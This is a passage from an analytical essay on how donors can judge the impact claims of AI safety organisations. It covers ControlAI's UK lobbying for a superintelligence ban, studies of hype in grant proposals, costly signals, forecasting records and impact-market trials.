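Both coauthors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and has some ControlAI employees among its founders. Much of the data came from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. The coauthors disclosed all this at the top and published the work so that others could criticize it. Readers can therefore allow for the bias and redo the arithmetic, as in the table. The conclusion that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to prevent extinction warrants more skepticism, because a comparison of recruitment speeds can't support it without an estimate of how much each signature lowers the risk.

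### From a signature to a law

A public signature proves that a named politician was willing to be associated with a statement. ControlAI could hardly invent one, because the politician would object. The statement says that leading scientists and AI company CEOs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It calls for binding regulation but does not mention a ban, so the 125 signatories have not endorsed the ban that ControlAI wants $50 million a year to achieve.

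A signature also doesn't show how someone will vote. Parliament had a chance to test this in March 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amendment NC12 to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister could receive powers to shut down data centers or AI systems in a catastrophic emergency. The government would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggested that NC12 could contain the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere.

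Sobel and eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored the amendment. Twelve is about a quarter of the number of MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement, though an MP can support an amendment without sponsoring it. The government did not endorse the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that the MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy devoted much of a speech to NC12 and the danger of superintelligence escaping human control. Another MP supported last-resort powers over data centers. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that the House voted on, which all lost by at least 84 votes. The House never voted on NC12, and the bill passed without it.

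In a July article on PoliticsHome, Sobel asked the House of Lords to take up the idea. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a similar "kill switch" there, but the government rejected it. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government's reason was that blocking AI models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. The same argument supports an international ban, though the government did not draw that conclusion.

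ControlAI got closer to its real aim in September, when Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. The bill would make developing superintelligence in Britain a crime and require the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills introduced by individual MPs very rarely become law, because they lack government support and time for debate.

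ControlAI has shown that it can get its own text before Parliament, which is harder than collecting signatures, but not that it can change the government's position. Lgonza and the coauthor found 530 documented ministerial meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the technology from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. Access to ministers matters because Miotti and colleagues themselves expect ministers and officials, not ordinary legislators, to negotiate a treaty. For comparison, the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask campaign began, though that campaign had at least 120 staff and about 200,000 letter writers.

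Even a law might not lower the risk much. NC12 would have given ministers control over data centers in Britain, but the leading AI companies train many of their models abroad. A treaty would need enforcement in every country able to build superintelligence, and its value would also depend on whether superintelligence is as dangerous as ControlAI believes.

### Several groups and one change in opinion

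Good outside evidence shows that ControlAI was involved in some of these events. In January 2026, Lord Hunt opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His thanks are more convincing than ControlAI's own claim to have caused the debate, but they leave open whether he would have raised the issue without ControlAI.

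The government's response is harder to attribute to ControlAI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on October 19 the government proposed its own addition to the cybersecurity bill, meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause from the same week that would give the government broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems. NC12 had also asked for official reports on the causes of AI emergencies, so ControlAI could reasonably see some of its own ideas in the government's response.

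But the government had other reasons to act. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In July, Sobel cited what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that by September peers were asking for emergency powers over dangerous AI. A minister might have proposed the same clause without ever having heard of ControlAI. Donors seldom hear that accidents caused political change, because nobody can raise money by taking credit for accidents.

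In the US, several groups claim to have influenced the same legislators. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, says it has shifted discussion in Congress. MIRI told donors that members of Congress had praised its book's effect on their thinking. ControlAI reports meeting with 18 members. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and each group could cite the bill as a sign that its work was succeeding. As with careers, all their claims could be true even if the total credit claimed adds up to more than one bill.

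According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and likely presidential candidates were hurrying to publish plans for AI. Both could have influenced Sanders without help from lobbyists. But ControlAI said it was working with legislators abroad on bans like its British one, so it may have played some part. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. The candidates' interest is a sign of progress on ControlAI's fourth barrier only if it extends to superintelligence, not just AI in general.

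ControlAI's own measure of influence has a similar weakness. The group counts public declarations about superintelligence or extinction by lawmakers it has briefed, and by April it had counted 21 in Britain. The total includes declarations by lawmakers who would have spoken anyway after reading about Mythos, as long as a briefing came first, so it will rise as the subject gets more news coverage even if the briefings have no effect.

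ControlAI could correct for this as it expands into new countries. If it randomly chose which half of a parliament's members to approach first, the other half would show how many lawmakers speak up without being approached. For example, if 10% of the first half and 6% of the second had spoken publicly about extinction from AI after six months, ControlAI could claim credit for 4 percentage points and attribute the other 6 to the news and other groups. Lawmakers talk to one another, so some of its influence would spread to the second half, and its true effect might be larger. The test would require little extra work, since ControlAI plans to approach everyone eventually.

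## Whether exaggeration pays in research grants

The cases so far don't show whether a high claim brings in more money, because they are few and differ in many other ways. Science funders receive thousands of similar proposals and record which ones they fund, so researchers have looked there for a link between high claims and funding.

### Promotional words and the chance of funding

*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examined 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. It also examined 3,210 proposals that researchers at one leading US university had sent to two public funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The study counted how often each proposal used any of 139 promotional adjectives, such as "unique", "revolutionary" and "fundamental".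 In a typical proposal, about 1% of the words were on the list, or one every four sentences.

Proposals with more promotional words were more likely to win, even after Peng and colleagues adjusted for the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants, age and gender. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. In a proposal of average length, an extra percentage point means nearly doubling the promotional words, from about 29 to 57, which raises the predicted chance of funding from about 15% to about 20%. From the least promotional proposals to the most, the predicted chance rose from 11% to 21%. The NIH and NSF proposals showed a similar but less certain pattern.

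Actual funded and rejected proposals differed much less than this. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, compared funded and rejected medical proposals from what appears to be overlapping data. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded proposals and 0.98% of rejected ones, a difference of about one word in a 2,800-word proposal. At the NIH, the difference was three or four words in 8,500.

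### Why the association does not show that hype works

The simplest alternative explanation is that applicants with better ideas describe them in stronger terms. Strongly worded proposals could then win more funding even if reviewers judged only the ideas and ignored the wording.

| | Proposals | Promotional words | Funded | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ideas | 250 | 1.10% | 75 | 175 |
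| Ordinary ideas | 750 | 0.95% | 90 | 660 |

The funded proposals then average 1.02% promotional words and the rejected ones 0.98%, the same gap that Qiu and colleagues found. Adjusting for the applicant's record would not fully remove the gap, because a researcher with an excellent record can have an ordinary idea.

Some of the words, such as "first", "largest" and "international", may also be factual. An applicant whose study is the largest of its kind isn't exaggerating by saying so. Applicants who asked for the most money used more promotional words than those who asked for the least (1.1% against 0.9%), perhaps because their projects were bigger.

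Peng and colleagues think that promotional language largely reflects good ideas and helps reviewers recognize them. They scored each Novo Nordisk proposal for novelty by checking whether its bibliography combined journals that researchers rarely cite together. Proposals with more promotional words scored higher. Funded proposals with more promotional words also led to papers in more prominent journals. Those journals' average impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles, was 6.9 for proposals with 1% promotional words and 8.6 for those with 2%. An extra percentage point was also associated with about one more paper, and the median was four.

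This is some evidence against the view that hype is empty, but it has two weaknesses. The novelty score did not predict funding, so this kind of novelty can't explain why the more promotional proposals won. And an applicant who writes persuasively for a grant panel probably also writes persuasively for journal editors, so publication in a prominent journal is not an independent test of the idea. *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, by Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, found that the kinds of wording that raised reviewers' scores did not predict better results.

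Showing that hype causes success requires changing the words and leaving everything else alone. Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words in NIH and NSF proposals with neutral synonyms ("revolutionary" became "different") and had a language model rate how positive the text sounded. When all the promotional words were replaced, about nine in ten proposals were rated less positive, which is to be expected because most of those words are positive. No grant reviewer read the altered versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the words affect funding. The positivity score also stopped predicting funding once Peng and colleagues controlled for the number of promotional words, so if the words help, it is probably not by making the tone more positive.

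The only experiment here with human readers found no effect. In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell added six promotional phrases, such as "convincing evidence", to the abstracts of papers on spinal care. They asked chiropractic students to rate the original and altered abstracts for rigor, novelty and the researchers' competence, among other things. By January 2025, 36 students had taken part, and their ratings of the two versions differed by less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. But students with no money to award are a poor substitute for a grant panel, and a trial this small could easily miss an effect as large as Peng and colleagues' figures imply.

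### What applicants admit

Counting adjectives is also a poor way to measure exaggeration, because a proposal can make a wild forecast in sober language. Chubb and Watermeyer asked about the forecasts themselves in interviews. At the time, applicants for public research money in the UK and Australia had to include an impact statement predicting how their work would benefit society. These statements are the closest equivalent in ordinary research funding to self-reported leverage.

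Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘regularly lie to get research grants’* (2016) describes interviews with 50 senior academics at two research-intensive universities in different countries. They worked in fields from the humanities to the physical sciences, and some had also reviewed other people's impact statements. Interviewees called the predictions in such statements "charades" and "made-up stories". One UK professor said of such a claim, "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes."

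Few of them seem to have been proud of this, but many thought it justified. Some described it as survival, because their universities expected them to win grants. An Australian professor said that anyone too ethical to exaggerate would be in trouble with their head of department. Others argued that nobody can predict what basic research will lead to, so a funder that insists on a prediction will get an invented one. The blogger Mathews quotes another professor from the interviews, who put the real research in the middle of a proposal and told "some untruths about what it might do" on the fringes. The problem was worst in fields with no obvious practical use, such as theoretical physics and literary theory, according to Chubb and Watermeyer's article in The Conversation, *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*.

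Fifty interviews at two universities can't show how common exaggeration is, so the Times Higher Education headline overstates the findings. The interviews show that academics believe exaggeration helps win grants, but not whether it does, because someone who has always embellished doesn't know how an honest proposal would have done.

A larger survey by Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, gives a rough idea of how often applicants exaggerate. It questioned applicants and reviewers at the main research funder in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. About 75% of applicants said they had at least sometimes overstated their confidence in a proposal's predictions over the previous decade, and 28% said they had done so regularly. This was the most common questionable practice in the survey. These results are hard to reconcile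 with Peng and colleagues' belief that scientists are as trustworthy in their promotional language as they are with data.

Conix and colleagues expected people who admitted to more questionable practices to report more success in winning grants, but found no such link. This is only weak evidence that exaggeration doesn't pay very well, because the comparison grouped exaggeration with unrelated habits, such as putting too little effort into reviewing.

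### How the language has grown

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined the summaries of 901,717 projects that the NIH funded from 1985 to 2020. They looked for adjectives whose frequency had changed and judged 139 of them promotional. Of these, 130 had become more common, and the share of summaries with at least one promotional adjective rose from 72% to 97%. Peng and colleagues took their list from this study.

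Millar and colleagues found an average increase of 1,378% per word, mostly because of words that were once very rare, such as "sustainable", which appeared only once in 1985. Promotional words as a whole roughly doubled in frequency, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words. Even this increase may be slightly overstated, because they decided which words were promotional by reading how applicants used them in 2020, and could easily have missed words that were fashionable in 1985 but had since died out.

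They had no rejected proposals to compare, so they could not say whether the growing hype helped anyone win. They also pointed out that the NIH tells applicants it will score them on "significance" and "innovation", which encourages them to use such words. The words have probably lost some of their force. By 2020, "novel" appeared in 36% of the summaries and may have meant little more than "new", but leaving it out could suggest that the work wasn't new. Even if hype helps one applicant, it can't help all of them, because more exciting proposals don't increase the number of grants the NIH can afford.

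### Proposals written with language models

Language models let every applicant produce polished prose with little effort. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied how this has affected US research funding. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) calls the study one of the first of its kind. The researchers had a language model rewrite project summaries from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and noted which words became more or less common. They used those differences to estimate how much of each later summary a model had written or revised. The estimates rose sharply from 2023.

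Qian and colleagues obtained about 5,700 confidential NIH and NSF proposals, including rejected ones, from two large US universities. They compared proposals by the same researcher, so talent and reputation could not explain the results. At the NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use. There was no detectable difference at the NSF. Proposals with more AI use were also more similar to what the same agency had funded the year before. The similarity apparently came from content and not just style, because having a model rewrite the 2021 summaries barely changed how similar they were to earlier grants. NIH projects with high AI use later produced about 5% more papers, but not detectably more highly cited ones.

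Qian and colleagues stress that their results are only correlations, so they don't show that NIH reviewers were rewarding polish. Researchers may use AI more for safe, routine projects, which the NIH might have favored anyway. AI use is also not the same thing as hype. When Qian and colleagues removed promotional words from the analysis, their estimates of AI use hardly changed.

Even if AI doesn't make proposals more boastful, it matters that they now take less work to write. A careful cost-effectiveness model used to take an applicant days, which showed at least some commitment. A language model can now draft one quickly, and the applicant can ask for new versions until the answer looks good. The NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own work, but such a rule is hard to enforce and doesn't address whether a claim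 is true.

### What carries over to AI safety

The interview findings probably apply best to AI safety. Academics embellished most when they had to predict benefits that nobody could foresee or check, and AI safety organizations face the same problem when they estimate how much they reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But many academics saw the impact statement as a bureaucratic nuisance and knew they were making it up. An AI safety group usually exists to achieve the impact it predicts, so its founders are more likely to believe an inflated figure.

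The 46% figure does not apply to AI safety, because it describes adjectives and the claims that matter most in this field are numbers. Salamon's estimate of 800 lives per $100, for example, contains no adjectives. The field is also much smaller. Peng and colleagues needed thousands of proposals to detect a difference of about one word, while Jurkovic's model of AI safety careers started with 350 people in the entire field.

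In a small field, funders can also ask people they know about an applicant, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did with the Center for AI Policy. The more a funder relies on such opinions, the less an applicant gains by exaggerating in writing. Even in large competitions, the written proposal may matter less than applicants think. In 2018 the Dutch Research Council had extra reviewers score applications for grants of €800,000. Half of these reviewers, chosen at random, saw only a CV and a one-paragraph summary of each project. They agreed with a regular reviewer about which of two applications was better 55% of the time, compared with 59% for those who had read the full proposals. That difference could easily be due to chance.

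But knowing an applicant personally doesn't remove the applicant's incentive to exaggerate. Applicants can also exaggerate in conversation, and a funder's friends may have heard the same inflated claims. If exaggeration helps raise money anywhere in AI safety, it probably works best on small donors, who usually know nobody at the organization and have only the public appeal to go on.

Feedback is also slower in AI safety. An NIH grant often leads to papers within a year or two, so a funder that kept track could learn which kinds of applicants tend to disappoint. An AI safety funder can count papers too, but it can't check claims about reducing AI risk in the same way.

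AI safety funders could still test whether they favor applications that claim more impact. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, could take old applications, randomly raise or lower the claimed impact tenfold, and have people who had not seen the originals score them on its usual scale from −5 to +5. If scores typically vary by about 2 points, detecting a half-point effect would take about 250 ratings of each version. That is a lot for one small team, but several funders could share the work.

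## Which evidence of leverage is costly to fake

Most donors can't run experiments on old applications, so they need costly signals to choose among new ones. These are signals that an applicant with low leverage would find too burdensome to send.

### How a costly signal works

Michael Spence set out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If able people find studying easier, employers can use the degree to identify them, even when the course teaches nothing useful.

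Suppose again that ten of the 100 organizations have leverage 10 and ninety have leverage 1. An applicant gains 9 units by convincing the donor that its leverage is 10 instead of 1. Suppose also that the donor believes only applicants who pass a test, and that passing costs a genuine applicant 3 units and a pretender 12. Each of the ten gains 6 units by taking the test, while each of the ninety would lose 3, so only the ten take it and the donor can believe everyone who passes. Any test separates the two groups if it costs genuine applicants less than 9 units and pretenders more than 9. A test that costs both groups the same can't separate them. If a glossy annual report costs every applicant 5 units, all 100 will print one, and if it costs 12, none will.

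A test that is easy to enter can also work if pretenders usually fail it. Suppose each applicant publishes 20 forecasts about its own milestones, gives each a 70% chance, and wins the donor's trust if at least 12 come true. An organization that reaches 70% of its milestones passes 89% of the time, while one that reaches only 40% passes 6% of the time. Entering is then worth about 8 units to the genuine applicant and half a unit to the pretender, so even modest paperwork should deter pretenders.

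Spence assumed that applicants know their own quality. A founder who wrongly believes that their organization has leverage 10 will also give up as much as 9 units to prove it, so a test of what people are willing to give up can't detect sincere mistakes. An overconfident founder will enter a test that depends on real-world outcomes and fail it, which exposes the mistake.

### When silence counts against an applicant

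Applicants can withhold facts they couldn't lie about. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) show why withholding them may not help.

Suppose three groups finished 90%, 50% and 10% of the projects they promised last year. If none of them publishes its figure, a donor assumes the average, 50%, for each, so the group with 90% publishes. The average of the two silent groups is now 30%, so the group with 50% publishes too. The donor can then infer that the remaining group finished 10%.

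The argument fails if the donor can't tell whether a silent group is hiding a figure. Suppose half of all groups never kept count. Groups with 90% or 50% still publish if they know their figures, but those with 10% can stay silent and be mistaken for groups that didn't count. The average among silent groups is then 40%, four times what the worst groups achieved.

A group can also have a good reason to withhold details, as Green-Lowe did when he declined to name the congressional offices that had accepted CAIP's edits. Small donors often don't know which facts to ask for. Large funders can fix part of this by asking every applicant the same questions on a form, which makes missing numbers easy to notice.

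None of this applies to the figure donors most want, which is how far a group has lowered the risk of catastrophe. No group has a verifiable number for that, so donors have no reason to fault MIRI for leaving lives saved per dollar out of its 2025 appeal.

### Forecasts and plans that a donor can check later

A public record of forecasts is probably the best evidence that most AI safety groups could produce now. Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A group that is rightly 95% sure of a milestone can expect a score of about 0.05 if it says 95%, but 0.11 if it says 70% to protect itself, so it does best by stating what it believes.

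An organization can still cheat by forecasting only easy things, such as whether it will send a newsletter, or by dropping the record after a bad year. Donors can prevent both by choosing some of the questions and having an outsider score the forecasts. Parliamentary votes that ControlAI campaigns on would be a good subject for these forecasts.

The questions also have to be precise. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI aims to achieve three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028. The group didn't define a breakthrough, so judges in 2028 could count anywhere from none to five, depending on how sympathetic they are to the group.

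A good record shows that a group understands its own work, but it can't confirm a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

An organization can easily say how it would spend the next dollar, but a donor can check that claim a year later, and it addresses leverage more directly than a list of past achievements. For example, *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, gives two budgets for 2026: $4.1 million for about 13 staff and $5.1 million for about 16. The extra $1 million would pay for roughly three more people, at about $320,000 each. In early 2027 anyone can check how many staff Forethought has, but not how the three additional people affected the risk from AI.

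Money is interchangeable, so an applicant can request funding for an attractive project that it would have paid for anyway. It is harder for the applicant to point to such a project when a funder asks what it would cut if it received 20% less.

Other donors can also change what a dollar does. MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it had fallen short of its $6 million target and that a donor then offered $2.9 million to complete it. If that donor was ready to fill whatever gap remained, an extra $1,000 from someone else in December only saved the later donor $1,000. Soon afterward Dustin Moskovitz gave another $10 million. MIRI's small donors could hardly have foreseen this, and an honest account of what the next dollar would do was out of date within weeks.

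### What other people pay for

Acts in which someone else spends money or risks their reputation rank just behind a good forecasting record. Examples include payments from customers and a politician's signature on ControlAI's statement.

The nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong also rents out a conference campus in Berkeley. In 2024 it asked many organizations it knew to name the most they would pay to hold an event there, then charged them halfway between that sum and its own extra cost of hosting the event. An organizer who overstated the venue's value by $1,000 would have paid $500 more, so organizers had reason to understate it. On average they still put the value at about twice the cost. This is stronger evidence than praise because exaggerating would have cost the organizers money. It measures what the venue is worth to its customers, though, and a donor still has to decide whether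 their events do any good.

Market prices can mislead when the applicant chooses which price to use. The same nonprofit helped build the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, which had about 10 million page views in 2025. Buying that many clicks at $2 each would have cost $20 million, while running advertisements on the site would have earned about $20,000. The nonprofit published both figures, but an applicant who published only the first would make the site look a thousand times as valuable as the second figure suggests.

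Grants from large funders also cost someone money. FAR.AI named five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and called their commitments of more than $30 million "a strong vote of confidence". That description is fair, since large funders can investigate in private and turn many applicants away. But grantmakers usually spend other people's money, and the five approvals, like CAIP's eight refusals, are much weaker evidence if the funders follow one another's decisions.

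### Endorsements and testimony

An endorsement is useful if the endorser has examined the work, would lose credibility by being wrong and gains nothing from the donation. Many endorsements don't meet these conditions. AI Safety Camp, a program that trains researchers, quotes Zvi Mowshowitz in its appeal: "If I was going to back [a talent funnel], I'd start here." He bases this on what "everyone says" about the program, so a donor who has already heard those opinions learns little from his. He also doesn't say that he would back a talent funnel.

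Applicants choose which endorsements to print, so a group that has impressed only five of the 50 experts it knows can still show five endorsements. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* saw this problem and asked whether anyone had written the case against the program. The commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had declined it for a good reason. A 2022 participant said that MATS could not have replaced the camp for them.

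A former participant's testimony in defense of a program is credible, and it would take some effort to fake because nobody would remember an invented participant. But it concerns one person, and people whom the program failed rarely come forward to defend it. Open Philanthropy's surveys of people who changed careers also underrepresent people whom programs failed.

Donors learn more from references when they choose the referees themselves, or when the applicant publishes the unfavorable ones too. The 2025 appeal from the nonprofit behind LessWrong included a critic's recommendation against giving it money. Karnofsky was also seeking more informative endorsements when he asked the Singularity Institute to win over people who were not already sympathetic.

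Gifts from people who have benefited from an organization also need careful reading, because they are evidence of past value, which can be high even when further donations would achieve little. An AI safety researcher who gave the LessWrong nonprofit $3,000 asked readers to treat the gift only as a sign of "a pretty good donation opportunity" and of a wish to be cooperative. The researcher thought that money beyond the roughly $3 million needed to avoid deep cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.

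### Sacrifices and admissions

Founders who put in their own money or accept low pay show mainly that they are sincere. One reader, who thought the nonprofit behind LessWrong should halve its salaries while it was short of money, calculated that it paid its six staff an average of about $230,000 a year. Another reader put the pay of a senior technical employee at OpenAI at roughly $900,000 a year, including shares. Someone who turned down that job for the nonprofit's average salary would give up about $670,000 a year, but someone who never had such an offer may give up nothing, so a donor has to ask what other jobs the founder could have taken.

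Salamon took a low salary in 2009 and still overstated how robust her estimate was. Donors who insist on financial sacrifice will also favor founders with savings.

An admission against interest is evidence about honesty. One applicant told prospective donors that they should rate its work lower because it had not received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That admission could easily lose it donations, and an applicant that only wanted money would probably have kept quiet.

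The applicant was right about the direction, and not getting a grant from this fund may be more informative than getting one. According to one participant in a discussion of the fund, any single recommender can direct money to an organization. If there are six recommenders, and each has a 30% chance of funding a strong applicant and a 10% chance of funding a weak one, a strong applicant gets nothing 12% of the time and a weak one 53% of the time. Getting nothing therefore lowers the odds that an applicant is strong by a factor of about 4.5, while getting a grant less than doubles them, because only one recommender has to be in favor. Recommenders also have to stand aside when they have a conflict of interest, as about half of them have done for the nonprofit behind LessWrong. With three recommenders left, getting nothing lowers the odds by a factor of only about 2.

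AI Safety Camp made a similar admission about its matching funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match gifts up to $110,000, and the camp told donors that the fund would keep any unmatched money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. So by the camp's own account, the match is worth less than the doubling in the headline.

The easiest way to exploit this kind of evidence is to confess a small fault, or one that readers could have discovered anyway, so that they trust the large claims. A donor should therefore give an admission more weight if it concerns the main claim and nobody else could have revealed it. Even such an admission can't raise the estimate of leverage by itself, because it is evidence that leverage is lower.

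### Payment after results

A funder who pays only for results doesn't need to rely on forecasts. But most projects need money before they have results, and impact markets are meant to supply it. Investors fund a project at the start and receive impact certificates, which give them a share of any money a funder later pays for the project's results. An applicant can still exaggerate, but has to convince an investor who could lose money if the project achieves less than promised.

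Impact Markets' *Chaining Retroactive Funders* argues that a funder whose projects succeed one time in ten would save the cost of the other nine grants by paying only for successes. Most of that saving disappears if investors want their money back. If each project costs $100,000, investors break even only if they receive $1 million for the one success, the same as the cost of ten grants. The funder saves money only if investors choose projects better than it would. If one in five of their projects succeeded, the price of a success would fall to $500,000.

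Scott Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold tested this in 2023. They promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects, and investors backed 18. Six months later five judges valued the results, and at their median values only one project made a profit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*. That project was a university course on clear thinking and effective altruism. An investor had bought all of its impact certificates for $300 and sold them for $7,500. The organizers then raised their offers for two other projects they liked, which made three of the 18 profitable. In total, investors had spent $33,220 on work the organizers valued at $21,125 to $31,125.

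The investors did not choose especially well by the judges' standards. They put $8,000 into subsidies for prediction markets that the judges saw little need for. Nobody invested in a news site built on forecasts. Its founder paid for it himself, and the organizers later valued his work at $6,000. Investors would still have lost money at the $20,000 valuation he had asked for.

Judging projects in hindsight still involved guesswork. Alexander calculated that the course might be worth $100,000 if a few students went on to give generously or do useful work, but most judges chose between $5,000 and $10,000. One judge thought an unfinished project in India deserved $50,000, while the median was $1,000. Paying after the fact meant that judges, who have less reason to exaggerate, argued about counterfactual impact instead of applicants. But one organizer was an investor, a judge and a final buyer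 of the same project, which weakened this advantage. Alexander rated the trial 4 out of 10.

A larger attempt followed in 2024 on Manifund, a charity platform that grew out of the first one. Five funders that together gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year agreed to judge finished projects as if they were new grant applications certain to succeed. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. Alexander's direct grants in the same round totaled $1.35 million and had already funded many of the obviously good projects.

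After that round and two smaller programs, Manifund (2024) had not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. In one of the smaller programs, the best projects received nothing from investors, so a simple prize would have done as well. The judges there lost interest, and the last evaluation was a month late. Users found the system confusing, and some disliked having to seek a profit from charity.

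*What happened to impact markets?*, a later account from Manifund, reports that nobody signed up for a conference session its author offered on the subject. The author still regards impact markets as the best way to coordinate philanthropy at scale, but says small trials weren't worth the complication. Founders could get many of the benefits by starting ordinary companies, which can sell shares to early backers and results to large funders.

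A commenter on *What happened to impact markets?* objected that people have little incentive to work for a payment they can't count on. Matthew Farr's request shows the risk. In *[Retroactive] Funding for developing new "substrate-flexible risk" threat model*, he asked for at least $10,920 for about a year of part-time research that he had paid for himself. With 42 days left to contribute, he had raised nothing. One open request can't show how such requests usually end, but few researchers could plan a career around retroactive funding.

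AI safety adds two difficulties. Nobody can observe a prevented catastrophe, so a funder can pay only for papers, laws or other intermediate steps. A certificate's price also can't fall below zero, so investors share the reward for success but pay nothing for the damage. If a project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm, it does 5 units of harm on average, yet investors would value its certificates at 5.

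### How the cases compare

| Case | Unit claimed | Who estimated it | Checkable part | Discount applied | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon, 2009 | 8 lives per dollar | An employee of the institute | The institute's papers and budget | GiveWell declined to recommend the institute in 2012 | Lowered in 2013, with no new number |
| Employers, 2017 and 2018 | Medians of $250,000 to $3 million per hire | The employers, asked by 80,000 Hours | Job openings and hiring rates | 80,000 Hours advised against relying on the precise numbers | Means of $88,737 to $7.31 million in 2024, depending on the question |
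| CAIP, 2025 | Meetings held, bills edited | Its executive director | Press releases; the edits only in private | Eight funders gave nothing | Less hopeful in May 2025 than in late 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 2 to 5 times the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant | Its own staff | The recommended grants, but seldom the marginal one | Left to each donor | None published |
| ControlAI, 2026 | 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year | Two of the appeal's three authors | Signatures, briefings, advertising prices | Left to each donor | New title, same estimate |

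CAIP made the most checkable claims, but it still shut down. A funder could believe that every meeting and edit happened and still doubt that they had lowered the risk. Salamon and Miotti et al. went further and estimated the result that donors care about, which no count of papers or signatures could confirm. Coefficient Giving's claim is easier to check than theirs but harder than CAIP's, because an outside panel could partly test it.

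Unlike the rest, the employers were answering a survey, not asking readers for money. The funders who turned down CAIP and the institute applied their discounts as a yes-or-no decision, which gives other donors much less information than a lowered figure would.

Hardly any of the revisions followed from a measured result. CAIP comes closest to an exception, since Green-Lowe lowered his hopes after Congress passed none of the bills he worked on.

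### What strict tests cost

A donor who accepts only evidence that is hard to fake will favor work that produces it. Duncan Sabien described MIRI as trying unusual things that each have a small chance of working. If that chance is 5%, a group that runs 20 of them should expect one success and might easily have none. The group can forecast those odds honestly and get an excellent Brier score, but a donor who counts successes will prefer a group that reliably finishes minor reports. Discreet lobbying has the same disadvantage because the best evidence for it is often confidential.

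New groups have no track record, so they can't pass this test even if their leverage is high. Suppose a donor can fund ten of 100 applicants. Ten applicants have leverage 10, but five of those are too new to pass, and the other 90 applicants have leverage 1. Choosing ten at random would produce an expected total leverage of 19. Funding the five that pass and choosing the other five at random would produce about 57, and a perfect test would produce 100. The test is well worth using, but the donor still achieves only a little over half of what was possible.

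Tests also reward skill at passing them, such as skill at writing proposals. One donor reviewed dozens of AI policy groups in 2024, spending an hour or two on each. The donor gave the nonprofit behind LessWrong $200 solely to reward an excellent funding proposal, which had changed the donor's mind about the nonprofit. The same donor wouldn't fund groups whose activities were unclear, but admitted that describing the work takes time away from doing it. The nonprofit's appeal the next year was almost 15,000 words long. One supporter enjoyed it but said so much detail was "definitely not important" for their continued donations.

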